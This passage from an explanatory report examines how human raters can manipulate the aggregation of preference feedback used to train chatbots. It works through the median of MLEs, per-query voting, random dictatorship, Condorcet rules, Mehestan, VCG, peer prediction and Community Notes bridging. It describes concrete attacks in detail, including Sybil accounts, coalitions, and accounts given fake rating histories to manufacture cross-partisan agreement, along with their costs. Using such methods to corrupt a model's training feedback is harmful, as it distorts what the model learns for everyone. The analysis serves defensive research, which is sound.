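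Suppose a model must choose between answer $a$, which has 0.5 units of accuracy and 0.5 units of warmth, and answer $b$, which has 0.75 units of accuracy and no warmth. Three raters weigh the two features as follows.

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on warmth | Benefit from $a$ | Benefit from $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
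| Median weights | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 |

With honest reports, the median weights favour $a$. If rater 1 claims not to care about warmth, the median weight on warmth falls from 3 to 1. Answer $a$ then scores 3 and $b$ still scores 3.75, so the model chooses $b$, which leaves rater 1 better off and the other two worse off.

The lie works because the model can't write one answer that combines the higher accuracy of one option with the greater warmth of the other. If it could write an answer with three quarters of a unit of accuracy and half a unit of warmth, it would do so whenever both median weights were positive, and Rater 1 would have no reason to understate a liking for warmth.

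### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues built a training method on this observation. An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is the set of feature weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each rater's labels to estimate how much that rater values each feature.
2. Draw a margin of error around each estimate. The margin is wider when the rater's examples say little about a feature.
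3. Take the median weight for each feature across raters, and repeat this for every combination of weights within the margins. The result is a set of possible median weights.
4. Score each possible policy by the lowest reward it would get from any weights in that set, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Under this method, the lie described in "Pooled comparisons as a Borda count", where one of eleven raters pretended to love a punctuation quirk that nobody cared about, has no effect. The other ten raters report a weight of zero for the quirk, so the median stays at zero.

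The guarantees assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the model can vary the average amount of each feature independently of the others. The second assumption is hard for a chatbot to meet, since a longer answer is also less concise and a franker answer may be less polite.

Under these assumptions, the method is only approximately strategyproof. With high probability, rater $i$'s gain from lying is at most of order

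$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of raters, $n$ the number of labels from each rater, and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. The factor $\kappa_i$ is larger when rater $i$'s examples cover the possible policies poorly. Four times as many labels halve the bound.

Some incentive to lie remains because the estimates are uncertain. A rater who slightly likes a feature may appear to dislike it after an unlucky run of labels, and exaggerating makes this mistake less likely. Lying can't change $\kappa_i$, which depends on the examples and not on the labels. This protection assumes that the developer picks the examples, so it wouldn't cover chatbot users who write their own prompts.

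The other guarantee concerns how well the model serves honest raters. Its average benefit to them falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+k\,C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ measures how well the examples cover the best policy. The first term comes from using the median in place of the average, and the second from estimation error.

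These bounds are useful only with a great deal of data. With 40 raters and only ten features, and ignoring $C$, the unknown constants and the logarithms, the first term is 0.5. Reducing the second to 0.1 would take 1.6 million labels from each rater, while InstructGPT's contractors covered an average of about 800 prompts each. The method may do better than its bounds, but they offer little assurance at InstructGPT's scale. The factor of $k$ in the second term remains even if all the raters want the same thing.

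The first term also relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as the number of raters grows. This holds when opinions are spread symmetrically but can fail when they are lopsided. If 70 raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 30 give it a weight of 1, the total is +23, but the median is −0.1. The method would remove a feature that benefits raters overall, and recruiting more raters with the same mix of opinions wouldn't help.

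Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their guarantee for one lying rater, not for a coalition. Under their assumptions, when data are plentiful, the best model has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one, so the rule amounts to a majority vote on each feature. A coalition of 10% of raters can therefore reverse the result on any feature where the majority among honest raters is smaller than about 56%, and it can do this on many features at once.

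### Voting on each query

A developer can also hold a separate vote on each choice between two answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each rater's preferences, work out which answer that rater would choose, and combine these votes. They can use any combining rule that follows a unanimous vote and never makes an answer less likely because someone voted for it, such as a simple majority, a larger majority or the vote share.

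No single rater can gain by misreporting under such a rule, because a rater's benefit is a sum over all the queries, and voting for the preferred answer is the best the rater can do on each one. Exaggerating doesn't help either, because a rater who would choose one kind of answer 60% of the time casts the same single vote as one who would choose it every time.

This result assumes that the raters' preferences are known, but in practice their votes are predicted from the comparisons they have made. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested such predictions on datasets including Community Alignment, which contains choices between chatbot answers by people in five countries. With an average of 57 comparisons per person, the fitted preferences correctly predicted 74.5% of held-out choices. About a quarter of the votes on new queries might therefore be wrong, and a rater could reduce the errors in their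 own votes by answering more consistently than they feel.

Coalitions can gain by trading votes. Suppose three raters decide by majority whether a chatbot should tell jokes and whether it should use emojis. Rater 1 gains 3 from jokes and loses 1 from emojis. Rater 2 gains 3 from emojis and loses 1 from jokes. Rater 3 loses 3 from each. Honest votes reject both proposals by two to one. If raters 1 and 2 also vote for each other's favourite, both proposals pass. Raters 1 and 2 then gain 2 each, and rater 3 loses 6. Neither rater 1 nor rater 2 could have gained by misreporting alone.

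### Copying a randomly chosen rater

If the developer uses the vote share, the model gives each answer as often as raters choose it. On average, this has the same effect as copying a rater chosen by lottery, a rule known as random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce the lottery's average effect on every rater, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't have to run the lottery.

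Each rater's influence equals their weight in the lottery, which the developer sets in advance. A coalition with 10% of the weight therefore decides 10% of the answers. The next table compares this with a majority vote when a 10% coalition always votes for answer B.

| Honest support for A | How often the model gives A under a majority vote | How often it gives A when copying a random rater |
|---|---|---|
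| 52% | Falls from 100% to 0% | Falls from 52% to 47% |
| 60% | Stays at 100% | Falls from 60% to 54% |
| 90% | Stays at 100% | Falls from 90% to 81% |
| 100% | Stays at 100% | Falls from 100% to 90% |

The lottery limits the damage in close contests, where the result of a majority vote can reverse completely. But it also lets the coalition succeed some of the time when honest raters agree. If B is a dangerous answer that every honest rater rejects, the model would still give it one time in ten. A majority vote is much safer for such questions.

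Wojtowicz and colleagues used people's choices in four areas to measure what honest raters give up under the lottery. They compared the lottery with the model that would bring the greatest total benefit if everyone's preferences were known, measuring benefit relative to choosing between the two answers at random.

| Subject of the choices | Share of the benefit lost | Average gap between majority and minority |
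|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 66 percentage points |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 60 |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% | 52 |
| Moral dilemmas about whom to save | 41.8% | 41 |

The loss is larger where people disagree more, because copying a random rater often means siding with the minority. If every query split 80 to 20 and everyone cared equally, the loss would be 40%. For chatbot answers, the loss was 26%, although the average split was also 80 to 20. This is partly because queries on which people agree account for more of the total benefit, and the lottery does well on those.

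In theory, the loss has no upper limit. It is largest when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, but the researchers didn't find this pattern in these four datasets. When raters' choices were highly consistent, the lottery spread its benefits more evenly than the other rules they tested. They measured these losses only for the lottery, so the figures don't apply to majority votes on each query.

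### Rules that compare answers by majority vote

With three or more possible answers, a developer can hold a majority vote on every pair and combine the results. Three rules do this in different ways:

- Copeland's rule chooses the answer that beats the most rivals.
- Ranked pairs accepts the majority results one by one, starting with the largest, and skips any that would contradict those it has already accepted.
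- Maximal lotteries gives each answer a probability. It sets the probabilities so that no rival would, on average, win a majority vote against an answer drawn from the lottery.

All three rules choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the 100-rater example from "Pooled comparisons as a Borda count", where C had only two supporters, B remained the Condorcet winner after three of A's supporters buried it, so B still wins under all three rules. Even if all 49 of A's supporters bury B, they can get at most a tie under Copeland's rule or ranked pairs, and A has only a 2% chance of winning under maximal lotteries.

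Burying can still produce a very bad result under these rules. If all 98 supporters of A and B do it, C wins, beating each rival by 51 to 49.

The rules are also easier to manipulate when the third answer has substantial support. Suppose 48 raters rank the answers A, B, C; 6 rank them B, A, C; and 46 rank them C, B, A. B beats A by 52 to 48 and C by 54 to 46. If seven of A's supporters then report A, C, B, the majorities form a cycle. A beats C by 54 to 46, C beats B by 53 to 47, and B beats A by 52 to 48. Ranked pairs accepts the two larger majorities and skips the smallest, so A wins.

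| Rule | Effect of burying when C has 2 supporters | Effect of burying when C has 46 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 3 buriers make A win | 5 make A win |
| Copeland | 49 produce a three-way tie | 5 produce a three-way tie |
| Ranked pairs | 49 produce a tie between A and B | 7 make A win |
| Maximal lotteries | 49 give A a 2% chance | 7 give A a 33% chance, and 48 give it 88% |

Burying under maximal lotteries is risky because, with seven buriers, C's chance of winning also rises, from zero to 22%. If a burier values A at 1 and C at 0, burying benefits them only if they value B below 0.6.

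None of these rules protects against extra accounts. In the example where C has two supporters, three Sybil accounts that rank A first and B second would turn B's 51–49 lead over A into a 52–51 lead for A. The rules also need a majority result for every pair of answers, and the developer would have to predict most of these results.

### Limiting each rater's influence

Tournesol, a non-profit project, asks volunteers to compare YouTube videos and say which ones the site should recommend more. Its researchers designed an algorithm called Mehestan to combine the volunteers' scores. Mehestan first puts everyone's scores on a common scale, because two people with the same opinions may use different numbers. It then gives each video the score $z$ that minimises

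$$\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_i w_i\,|x_i-z|$$

where $x_i$ is volunteer $i$'s score and $w_i$ is that volunteer's weight. The sum on its own would give a weighted median. The extra term pulls the score towards zero, and a smaller $L$ makes the pull stronger.

In Mehestan, adding a volunteer with weight $w$ can move a video's score by at most $Lw$, however extreme their report. Suppose $L$ is 0.1, scores run from −1 to 1, and ten honest volunteers with a weight of 1 give a video the top score, so the result is 1. If attackers with the same weight then give it −1, five of them would lower the result to 0.5, and twenty would lower it to −1. The score shifts gradually as attackers join, whereas an ordinary median would stay at 1 with five attackers and fall to −1 with eleven.

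The weights also partly defend against Sybil accounts. If each unverified account has a weight of 0.01, an attacker needs 500 of them to match five verified volunteers. This approach disadvantages honest people who can't or won't verify their accounts, and videos with few ratings. If only three volunteers rate a video and all give it the top score, its result is 0.3. For a chatbot, the same approach would reduce the effect of a small campaign on an obscure subject, but it would also reduce the influence of the few honest raters who know the subject.

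Like E Pluribus Hugo, Mehestan wouldn't work on an anonymous pool of comparisons.

### Charging raters for their influence

Economists have long used payments to discourage lying. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, participants report how much each option is worth to them. The option with the highest total is chosen, and each participant pays for the loss their report causes everyone else. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to use VCG-style payments when a developer fine-tunes a model on several participants' reward models.

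Suppose ten raters together get a benefit of 9.9 from answer $a$ and nothing from answer $b$, while an eleventh gets 0.1 from $b$ and nothing from $a$. The eleventh can make the model choose $b$ by claiming that $b$ is worth 9.95. The mechanism then charges that rater 9.9, the amount the others lose, for a real gain of 0.1.

Two colluding raters can avoid the charge. If both claim that $b$ is worth 9.95, its total is 19.9. Removing either report would still leave $b$ ahead of $a$, so neither rater alone changed the result, and neither pays. One person with two accounts can do the same.

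Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that payments are often impractical. Charging raters would be especially awkward for a developer, who normally pays people to rate answers or relies on them to do it for free.

### Weighting raters by past accuracy

A developer can give raters influence based on their past accuracy instead of charging them. Hao and Duan proposed this in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) and extended the scheme in 2026. It works on questions whose answers the developer can check later. For example, drivers might judge which of two chatbot answers about traffic on a road is correct, and the platform could later check sensors in the road.

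Each rater reports the probability $\hat p$ that one answer is correct. The outcome $p$ turns out to be 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. After each round of questions, the platform updates the rater's weight:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}\left(1-\alpha\times\text{average of }(\hat p-p)^2\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly errors reduce a rater's weight. Because the error is squared, raters minimize their expected error by reporting what they believe. For example, a rater who believes an answer has a 70% chance of being correct expects an error of 0.21 after reporting 0.7, but 0.30 after reporting 1.

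Other formulas can reward lying. Hao and Duan give the example of a platform that awards a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and zero otherwise. A rater who believes the chance is 60% expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting 60% and 0.6 from reporting 80%. They also show that common methods for estimating reliability from agreement don't make honest reporting the best strategy, because raters can look reliable by siding with the majority. A coalition that forms the apparent majority would benefit in the same way.

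Collusion doesn't help raters gain weight under Hao and Duan's scheme, because each rater's weight depends only on their own reports and the outcomes. The scheme can also outperform the median, which never gives full influence to the one rater who is always right. Over $T$ rounds with $N$ raters, the scheme's total squared error exceeds that of the best single rater by at most $3\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$. With 50 raters and weekly updates, this limit averages 0.58 per round after a year, which is more than the 0.25 error from always reporting 50%. After 10,000 rounds, it averages 0.04.

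The proof of honesty assumes that raters want as much weight as possible, but a campaigner wants weight only as a means of changing the model. They could answer ordinary questions accurately and lie only about the campaign's subject. With 50 raters and 10,000 rounds, the recommended $\alpha$ is about 0.019. At that value, a campaigner who gave completely false answers to one question in 20 and perfect answers to the rest would take about 740 rounds to lose half their weight.

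A rater's weight never rises, but a rater who had lost influence could regain it by opening a new account if newcomers started with the full original weight. The platform would have to start newcomers with less weight, which would also reduce the influence of honest ones. Much of what chatbot raters judge, such as whether an answer is tactful or politically fair, also has no outcome that a developer could check.

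### Paying raters to predict one another

Peer prediction pays raters according to how well their reports predict other people's reports, so it doesn't require a correct answer. The simplest version, output agreement, pays two raters when they give the same label. This can discourage honest dissent, because a rater who prefers B but expects 70% of others to choose A is more likely to earn the payment by choosing A.

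Bayesian truth serum reduces this problem by also asking raters to predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted, so an unpopular answer can still earn a reward.

Collusion is a more basic problem, because if everyone agrees to choose the answer on the left, output agreement pays them all in full for labels that contain no information. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, worked out what happens when only some participants collude. They studied reports of how much carbon a soil sample contains. Each participant submits an estimate with a margin of error, and earns more when that estimate closely predicts the other participants' estimates.

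The payment depends only on the differences between reports. If several participants raise their estimates by the same amount, they still agree with one another, so they lose money only when the system compares them with honest participants. The penalty for each of them therefore falls as more participants join, and disappears when everyone does.

The table shows this for eight participants with equally precise estimates. It counts the penalty for one person who lies alone as 100%.

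| Members of the coalition | Penalty for each member | Total penalty for the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 171% |
| 4 | 57% | 229% |
| 7 | 14% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |

An organiser who promised to cover the members' losses would pay no more in total for a coalition of seven than for a single liar. A coalition making up 10% of a large pool would still face about 90% of the usual penalty, so peer prediction can discourage small groups that care about the payments. It would do less to stop an organiser who values the result more than the money. Song and colleagues call for sealed reports and identity checks that prevent one party from controlling every account.

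Their participants all measure the same physical quantity, so an honest report should be close to the others. People who rate chatbots can honestly disagree, so a similar payment rule would penalise a sincere minority along with the coalition.

### How the rules compare

The table assumes that each rule's conditions hold and that a coalition has 10% of the raters. Sybil accounts are a problem for every rule, although some rules limit how much each account can achieve. The section "Requiring agreement between opposed groups of raters" covers rules that count support only when it comes from opposed groups.

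| Rule | One lying rater | A 10% coalition | Sybil accounts | Cost to honest raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons (Borda count) | Can gain by burying or exaggerating | Can win close contests, partly through votes on other pairs | Each adds votes | The majority's favourite can lose |
| Median on one scale | Can't gain | Can reach the 56th percentile of honest values | Each adds a report | Strong minority preferences and expert knowledge count for little |
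| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Can gain a little, and less with more data | Can reverse features with an honest majority below 56% | Each adds a vote on every feature | Needs a great deal of data and features that vary independently |
| Majority vote on each query | Can't gain | Can reverse queries with an honest majority below 56% | Each adds a vote on every query | Strength of preference doesn't count |
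| Copying a random rater | Can't gain | Decides 10% of answers, even where honest raters all agree | Influence grows with their share of accounts | Lost 16% to 42% of the possible benefit in four datasets |
| Copeland, ranked pairs and maximal lotteries | Can sometimes gain by burying | Can win close contests, and can sometimes win by burying | Each adds a vote on every pair | Need a majority result for every pair of answers |
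| Mehestan | Can shift a score only slightly | Shifts a score by an amount that grows with its combined weight | Have little effect if unverified accounts have low weights | Items with few ratings stay near zero |
| VCG payments | Can't gain | Two members can be enough to avoid all charges | Two accounts can be enough to avoid all charges | Raters may have to pay |
| Weights based on accuracy | Can't gain weight by lying | Members can build up trust and then misuse it | New accounts can escape a bad record | Works only when the developer can check the answers |
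| Peer prediction | Loses money if the others are honest | Each member still faces about 90% of the penalty | The penalty disappears if one party controls every account | Sincere minorities may earn less |

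## Requiring agreement between opposed groups of raters

Bridging counts support only to the extent that it comes from raters who usually disagree with each other, which should make a one-sided campaign much less effective. Most aggregation rules instead give ten votes from like-minded people the same weight as ten votes from people who seldom agree. The best-documented large bridging system is Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Meta uses the same basic method. X also publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can rerun the system and test attacks on it.

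### How Community Notes scores a note

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula that predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

A rating of Helpful counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. The terms have these meanings:

- $\mu$ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- $i_u$ is the rater's leniency.
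- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single line. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- $i_n$ is the note's score, meaning the support that the other terms don't explain. X normally requires a score above 0.40.

A program chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, so people who rate notes alike end up close together on the line. It has no information about raters' politics beyond their ratings. It also penalises large values, five times as heavily for scores and leniency as for positions, so it attributes support to shared views where it can.

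Once the raters' positions are known, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings. Each rater's position goes on the horizontal axis, and the rating, minus $\mu$ and the rater's leniency, goes on the vertical axis. The slope is the note's position. The line's height at position zero is the note's score, which estimates what a neutral rater would think of it.

Suppose $\mu$ and every rater's leniency are each 0.17, the typical value on X. A Helpful rating then becomes 0.66 and a Not Helpful rating becomes −0.34. The table shows the result for raters at 0.5 and −0.5, ignoring the penalty.

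| Raters at 0.5 | Raters at −0.5 | Share of ratings that are Helpful | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Helpful | 10 Not Helpful | 50% | 0.16 |
| 100 Helpful | 10 Not Helpful | 91% | 0.16 |
| 10 Helpful | 8 Helpful, 2 Not Helpful | 90% | 0.56 |

The score is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, regardless of how many people are on each side. Adding ninety more supporters to one side therefore does not raise the score, but if eight people on the other side switch to supporting the note, its score rises well above the threshold.

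If nobody at −0.5 rates the note, many different lines fit equally well, and the penalty determines which one is chosen. Unanimous support from raters at 0.5 then produces a score of at most 0.29, even from thousands of people, while unanimous support from raters at zero could bring the score close to 0.66. This is a weakness because the penalty keeps new raters near zero until they have rated enough notes, as Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. The system initially treats new raters as neutral even though it has little information about them.

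### Manufacturing agreement

Selvam and colleagues tested whether a group could fake agreement between opposed raters. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI. The other three are at Stanford University, including the lead author, who is a former intern on the Community Notes team.

The attack works because a rater's position depends entirely on past ratings. One party can give its accounts different rating histories, so they appear to hold opposed views, and then have them all support the same note. In a simulation, 100 accounts that had each rated 100 notes ended up with positions spread between −0.4 and 0.4. The researchers ran all their experiments on copies of X's data, not on the live site.

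They then calculated how many extra ratings would push each recent note over the threshold. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

| Notes with a score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

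The paper's headline figure, 10.7% of notes below the median, applies if the attacker can place accounts anywhere from −1 to 1. It drops to 7.0% for the range that the simulated accounts reached. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe from an attack of this size.

The researchers estimated the cost at $30.50 per note, without accounting for X's other safeguards. This covers ten phone numbers at $3 a month each and ten ratings at five cents each. It excludes building the accounts' histories, which would add $50 if each account rated 100 notes at five cents each. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old, and paying for ten phone numbers throughout that time would cost $180.

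Reusing the same accounts on many notes would spread these costs but make the accounts easier to detect (see "Detecting coordinated raters"). A promoted note also may not stay up for long, because more people outside the group will rate it once it appears.

### Why a "Not Helpful" rating can raise a score

Selvam and colleagues also found that a Not Helpful rating sometimes raises a note's score. This can happen when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side.

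Suppose 20 raters at −0.5 all rate a note Helpful, and one rater at −1 rates it Not Helpful. The Not Helpful rating makes the fitted line rise more steeply from left to right, because the more extreme rater liked the note less than the moderate ones did. This raises the line's value at zero, which is the predicted rating from a neutral rater. With a penalty of about the size X uses, the note's score rises from 0.24 to 0.26. If the same person had rated the note Helpful, the score would have stayed at about 0.24.

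The researchers call this property undesirable but say that exploiting it is seldom an attacker's best move. Still, it means a defender can't identify a note's promoters just by looking for accounts that rated it Helpful.

### Asking raters instead of waiting for them

The attack depends on attackers choosing which notes to rate. X also asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed of notes that need ratings. To counter the attack, X now recalculates each note's score using only these solicited ratings. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't display the note.

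An attacker must now control accounts that X happens to ask for ratings. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, an attacker who wanted ten of the solicited ratings would need about 1,000 accounts, 100 times as many as before. These would cost about $3,000 at $3 each. The researchers chose the 1% rate as an illustration, and they base their case for the remedy on this cost calculation. Other contributors can still rate any note, so the check doesn't reduce the number of ratings.

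Requesting ratings from randomly chosen raters stops a small group from concentrating its votes on one item, much as random assignment protected reCAPTCHA from the people who rigged the Time poll. It offers less protection against a large coalition, because if 10% of all raters belong to a campaign, about 10% of a random sample will too.

The remedy can block a note that attackers have promoted, but it doesn't restore one that they have voted down.

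### Suppressing a note

Hiding a note can be easier than promoting one, because the attackers only need to prevent agreement. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* by running X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters were hostile and voted down helpful notes from one side of the divide, but otherwise rated honestly.

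Targeted notes began to do worse when about 5% of raters were hostile. At about 20%, the system blocked every helpful note on the targeted side and treated the other side's notes as before. Fewer hostile raters were needed when honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side. Depending on these conditions, a hostile share of 5% to 19% was enough to block 90% of the targeted notes.

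X's code includes a filter that removes people whose ratings often differ from the final decisions. In a related test, hostile raters voted down helpful notes from both sides, and the filter worked until these raters made up about 12% of the pool. Above that share, they changed so many decisions that their own ratings no longer looked wrong.

Five per cent of a system with over a million raters would be more than 50,000 people. But the simulation scattered each hostile rater's votes across many notes, whereas a real group could concentrate its votes on a few. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of well-placed hostile ratings could push many displayed notes below the threshold, before other safeguards were applied.

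The news site Indicator reported what may be the first documented case of political manipulation of Community Notes. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts worked to remove notes from 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservatives. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts and wrote notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election.

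An unusually high share of the notes on those posts lost their status. Indicator couldn't establish who was behind the accounts, and acknowledged that some of the accounts' objections were correct and some of their efforts failed. The identical wording is good evidence of coordination, but the evidence that the five accounts caused the removals is weaker, since notes on political posts often disappear anyway.

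### Why notes disappear without a campaign

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. X later withdrew 13,202 of them (30.2%). It was more likely to withdraw notes on posts about politics or health.

The number of ratings rose by 39% when a note went on display, and most of the new ratings were favourable. But raters who had usually disagreed with the note's writer became more negative, especially towards notes that later disappeared. These opponents supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. When the researchers recalculated the scores without these opponents' ratings, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most.

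Chuai and colleagues think that polarised or strategic rating explains the losses better than poor note quality does, but their data can't distinguish partisan reactions from coordination. A bridging rule gives opponents this influence by design, because a rejection by people who usually disagree with a note's writer should count as evidence that the note lacks support from both sides.

A few very active people also have a large effect. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters were also the most politically one-sided. When the researchers removed the ten most active raters out of about 1.3 million and reran the system, 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes (3%) lost their status. Nothing in the study suggests that the ten worked together. An equally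 active organised group could presumably have a similar effect, although X also checks scores with the most active 0.1% of raters left out.

Goyal and colleagues propose giving raters more influence if their past ratings track the quality of notes. They replace $i_n$ in the rating formula with $\rho_u i_n$, where $\rho_u$ measures how closely a rater's judgements follow the notes' estimated scores after removing the effects of leniency and position. Rewarding raters just for being predictable would backfire, because committed partisans are among the easiest to predict.

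On 45 million real ratings, this method matched the accuracy of the existing one with 26–40% fewer ratings. Simulated attacks also moved the scores of targeted notes less. The researchers don't claim that the method is strategyproof. As with Hao and Duan's accuracy weights, a patient group could build up influence and then misuse it.

### Group-aware consensus in a chatbot's principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project applied a form of bridging to the training of a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. After moderation, 275 statements remained. A program sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, then gave each statement a group-aware consensus score:

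$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

This method scores a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it. If 90% of both groups agree, the score is 0.81. If 99% of one group and 60% of the other agree, the score is only 0.59, even when the first group is twice as large as the second and 86% of all participants therefore agree.

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements, setting the cut-off at 0.723 to match the number of separate ideas in Anthropic's existing principles. They reworded these statements as instructions for choosing between two answers. A language model then used the instructions to judge answers during training, so the public's votes shaped the principles and not the individual comparisons. Ordinary human ratings still supplied the training data on helpfulness.

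*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, objects that this process still involves a kind of majority rule. The cut-off requires more than a simple majority in each group, since even if one group is unanimous, at least 72.3% of the other must agree. But it doesn't protect people who hold a minority view within their group.

The formula gives a coalition considerable power to block a principle. Suppose 90% of one group and 85% of the other support a statement, which gives a score of 0.77. If a coalition then joins the second group, makes up 10% of it, and always votes against the statement, the score falls to 0.69 and the statement fails. If that group contains a third of the participants, the coalition is about 3% of all participants. A coalition large and uniform enough for the program to treat as a separate group could veto almost anything, because one factor in the product would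 be close to zero.

Anthropic's experiment had some protection against this because a survey company selected participants to represent the US adult population, so an organiser could not simply send supporters to a public website. An open vote using the same formula would be much easier to obstruct.

### Bridging in preference training

Later proposals have stayed close to fact-checking. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting language models write notes and training them on ratings from people with diverse views, a method it calls Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. This would reward notes that appeal to both sides, but anyone who could fake that appeal on X would also influence the model. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on scientific citations, which doesn't require agreement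 between opposed groups.

The Community Notes formula would be hard to apply to ordinary chatbot ratings. Like Mehestan, it wouldn't work on an anonymous pool. It also needs many people to judge the same item. The median note had 37 ratings in *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), a study of 2.3 million notes. But a chatbot's answer may appear in only one comparison, which can't show whether opposed raters agree about it.

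A developer could overcome the shortage of ratings by requiring agreement between groups on general principles, as Anthropic did, or on kinds of answers. The developer could also train a separate reward model for each group of raters and reward only answers that score well on all the models. But attackers could still build false histories to get into several groups, and the developer would have to decide which divisions between raters matter.

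That decision can change the result substantially. Community Notes places all raters on one line, which roughly matches left and right in politics. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the second division, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Selvam and colleagues warn that if more lines are added, a system might start bridging differences in tone or humour that have little to do with people's views.

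Random solicitation would be easier to apply to chatbot training than the rating formula. A developer could send a sample of users' prompts and answers to randomly chosen raters, then compare their ratings with those that users volunteered. A large gap on one subject would be a reason to investigate. The developer wouldn't need to estimate anyone's politics, but the sample would have to include enough examples on obscure subjects, where a small campaign is most likely to succeed.

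### The cost of waiting for agreement

Bridging rejects or delays many good judgements along with the manipulated ones. X had published only 10.85% of the notes that Andreou and Sirivianos examined. In most of the simulations by Truong and colleagues, the system blocked over 40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest. They also cite research that found that notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, by which time most of a post's audience has already seen it.

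Delay matters less for a model that a developer retrains every few months, but it would be a serious problem for Cursor's five-hour updates. Losing good judgements may matter more. If one group rejects a well-supported fact, a strict bridging rule would withhold the reward for stating it, and the model might learn to give vague answers that offend nobody.

Anthropic's experiment gives mixed evidence on this. The model trained on the public's principles declined to give opinions on political questions more often than the one trained on Anthropic's. But when asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The participants had agreed on principles that favoured objectivity, and these could support a factual answer that some of them might have disliked.

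Community Notes can leave a post without a note when raters disagree, but a chatbot usually has to give an answer. If no answer to a question wins agreement from both sides, none is rewarded, and the model will tend to keep answering as it did before. A coalition that likes the model's current answers therefore only has to stop the two sides from agreeing on a change.

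## Detecting coordinated raters

A developer who can identify a campaign's members can discount only their ratings, instead of adopting a rule that also weakens honest votes. Evidence of coordination may appear in one person's votes, in similarities between people, or in the behaviour of the trained model. Honest raters can produce the same patterns, so every method risks penalising them.

### Votes that differ from everyone else's

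In its 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, LMSYS described a test for unusual users, whom it identified by IP address. For each vote, a program looks up how earlier visitors voted on the same two models. It codes a win for one model as 1 and a win for the other as 0. A new vote $H'$ then gets the value

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of earlier votes that are at least } H'}{1+\text{number of earlier votes}}$$

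A small $p$ means few earlier visitors made the same choice. The program adds up $-2\ln p$ over the user's first $j$ votes and flags the user if the total exceeds a cut-off from the chi-squared distribution with $2j$ degrees of freedom. It checks at five random points in the first 100 votes so that users can't plan around the checks.

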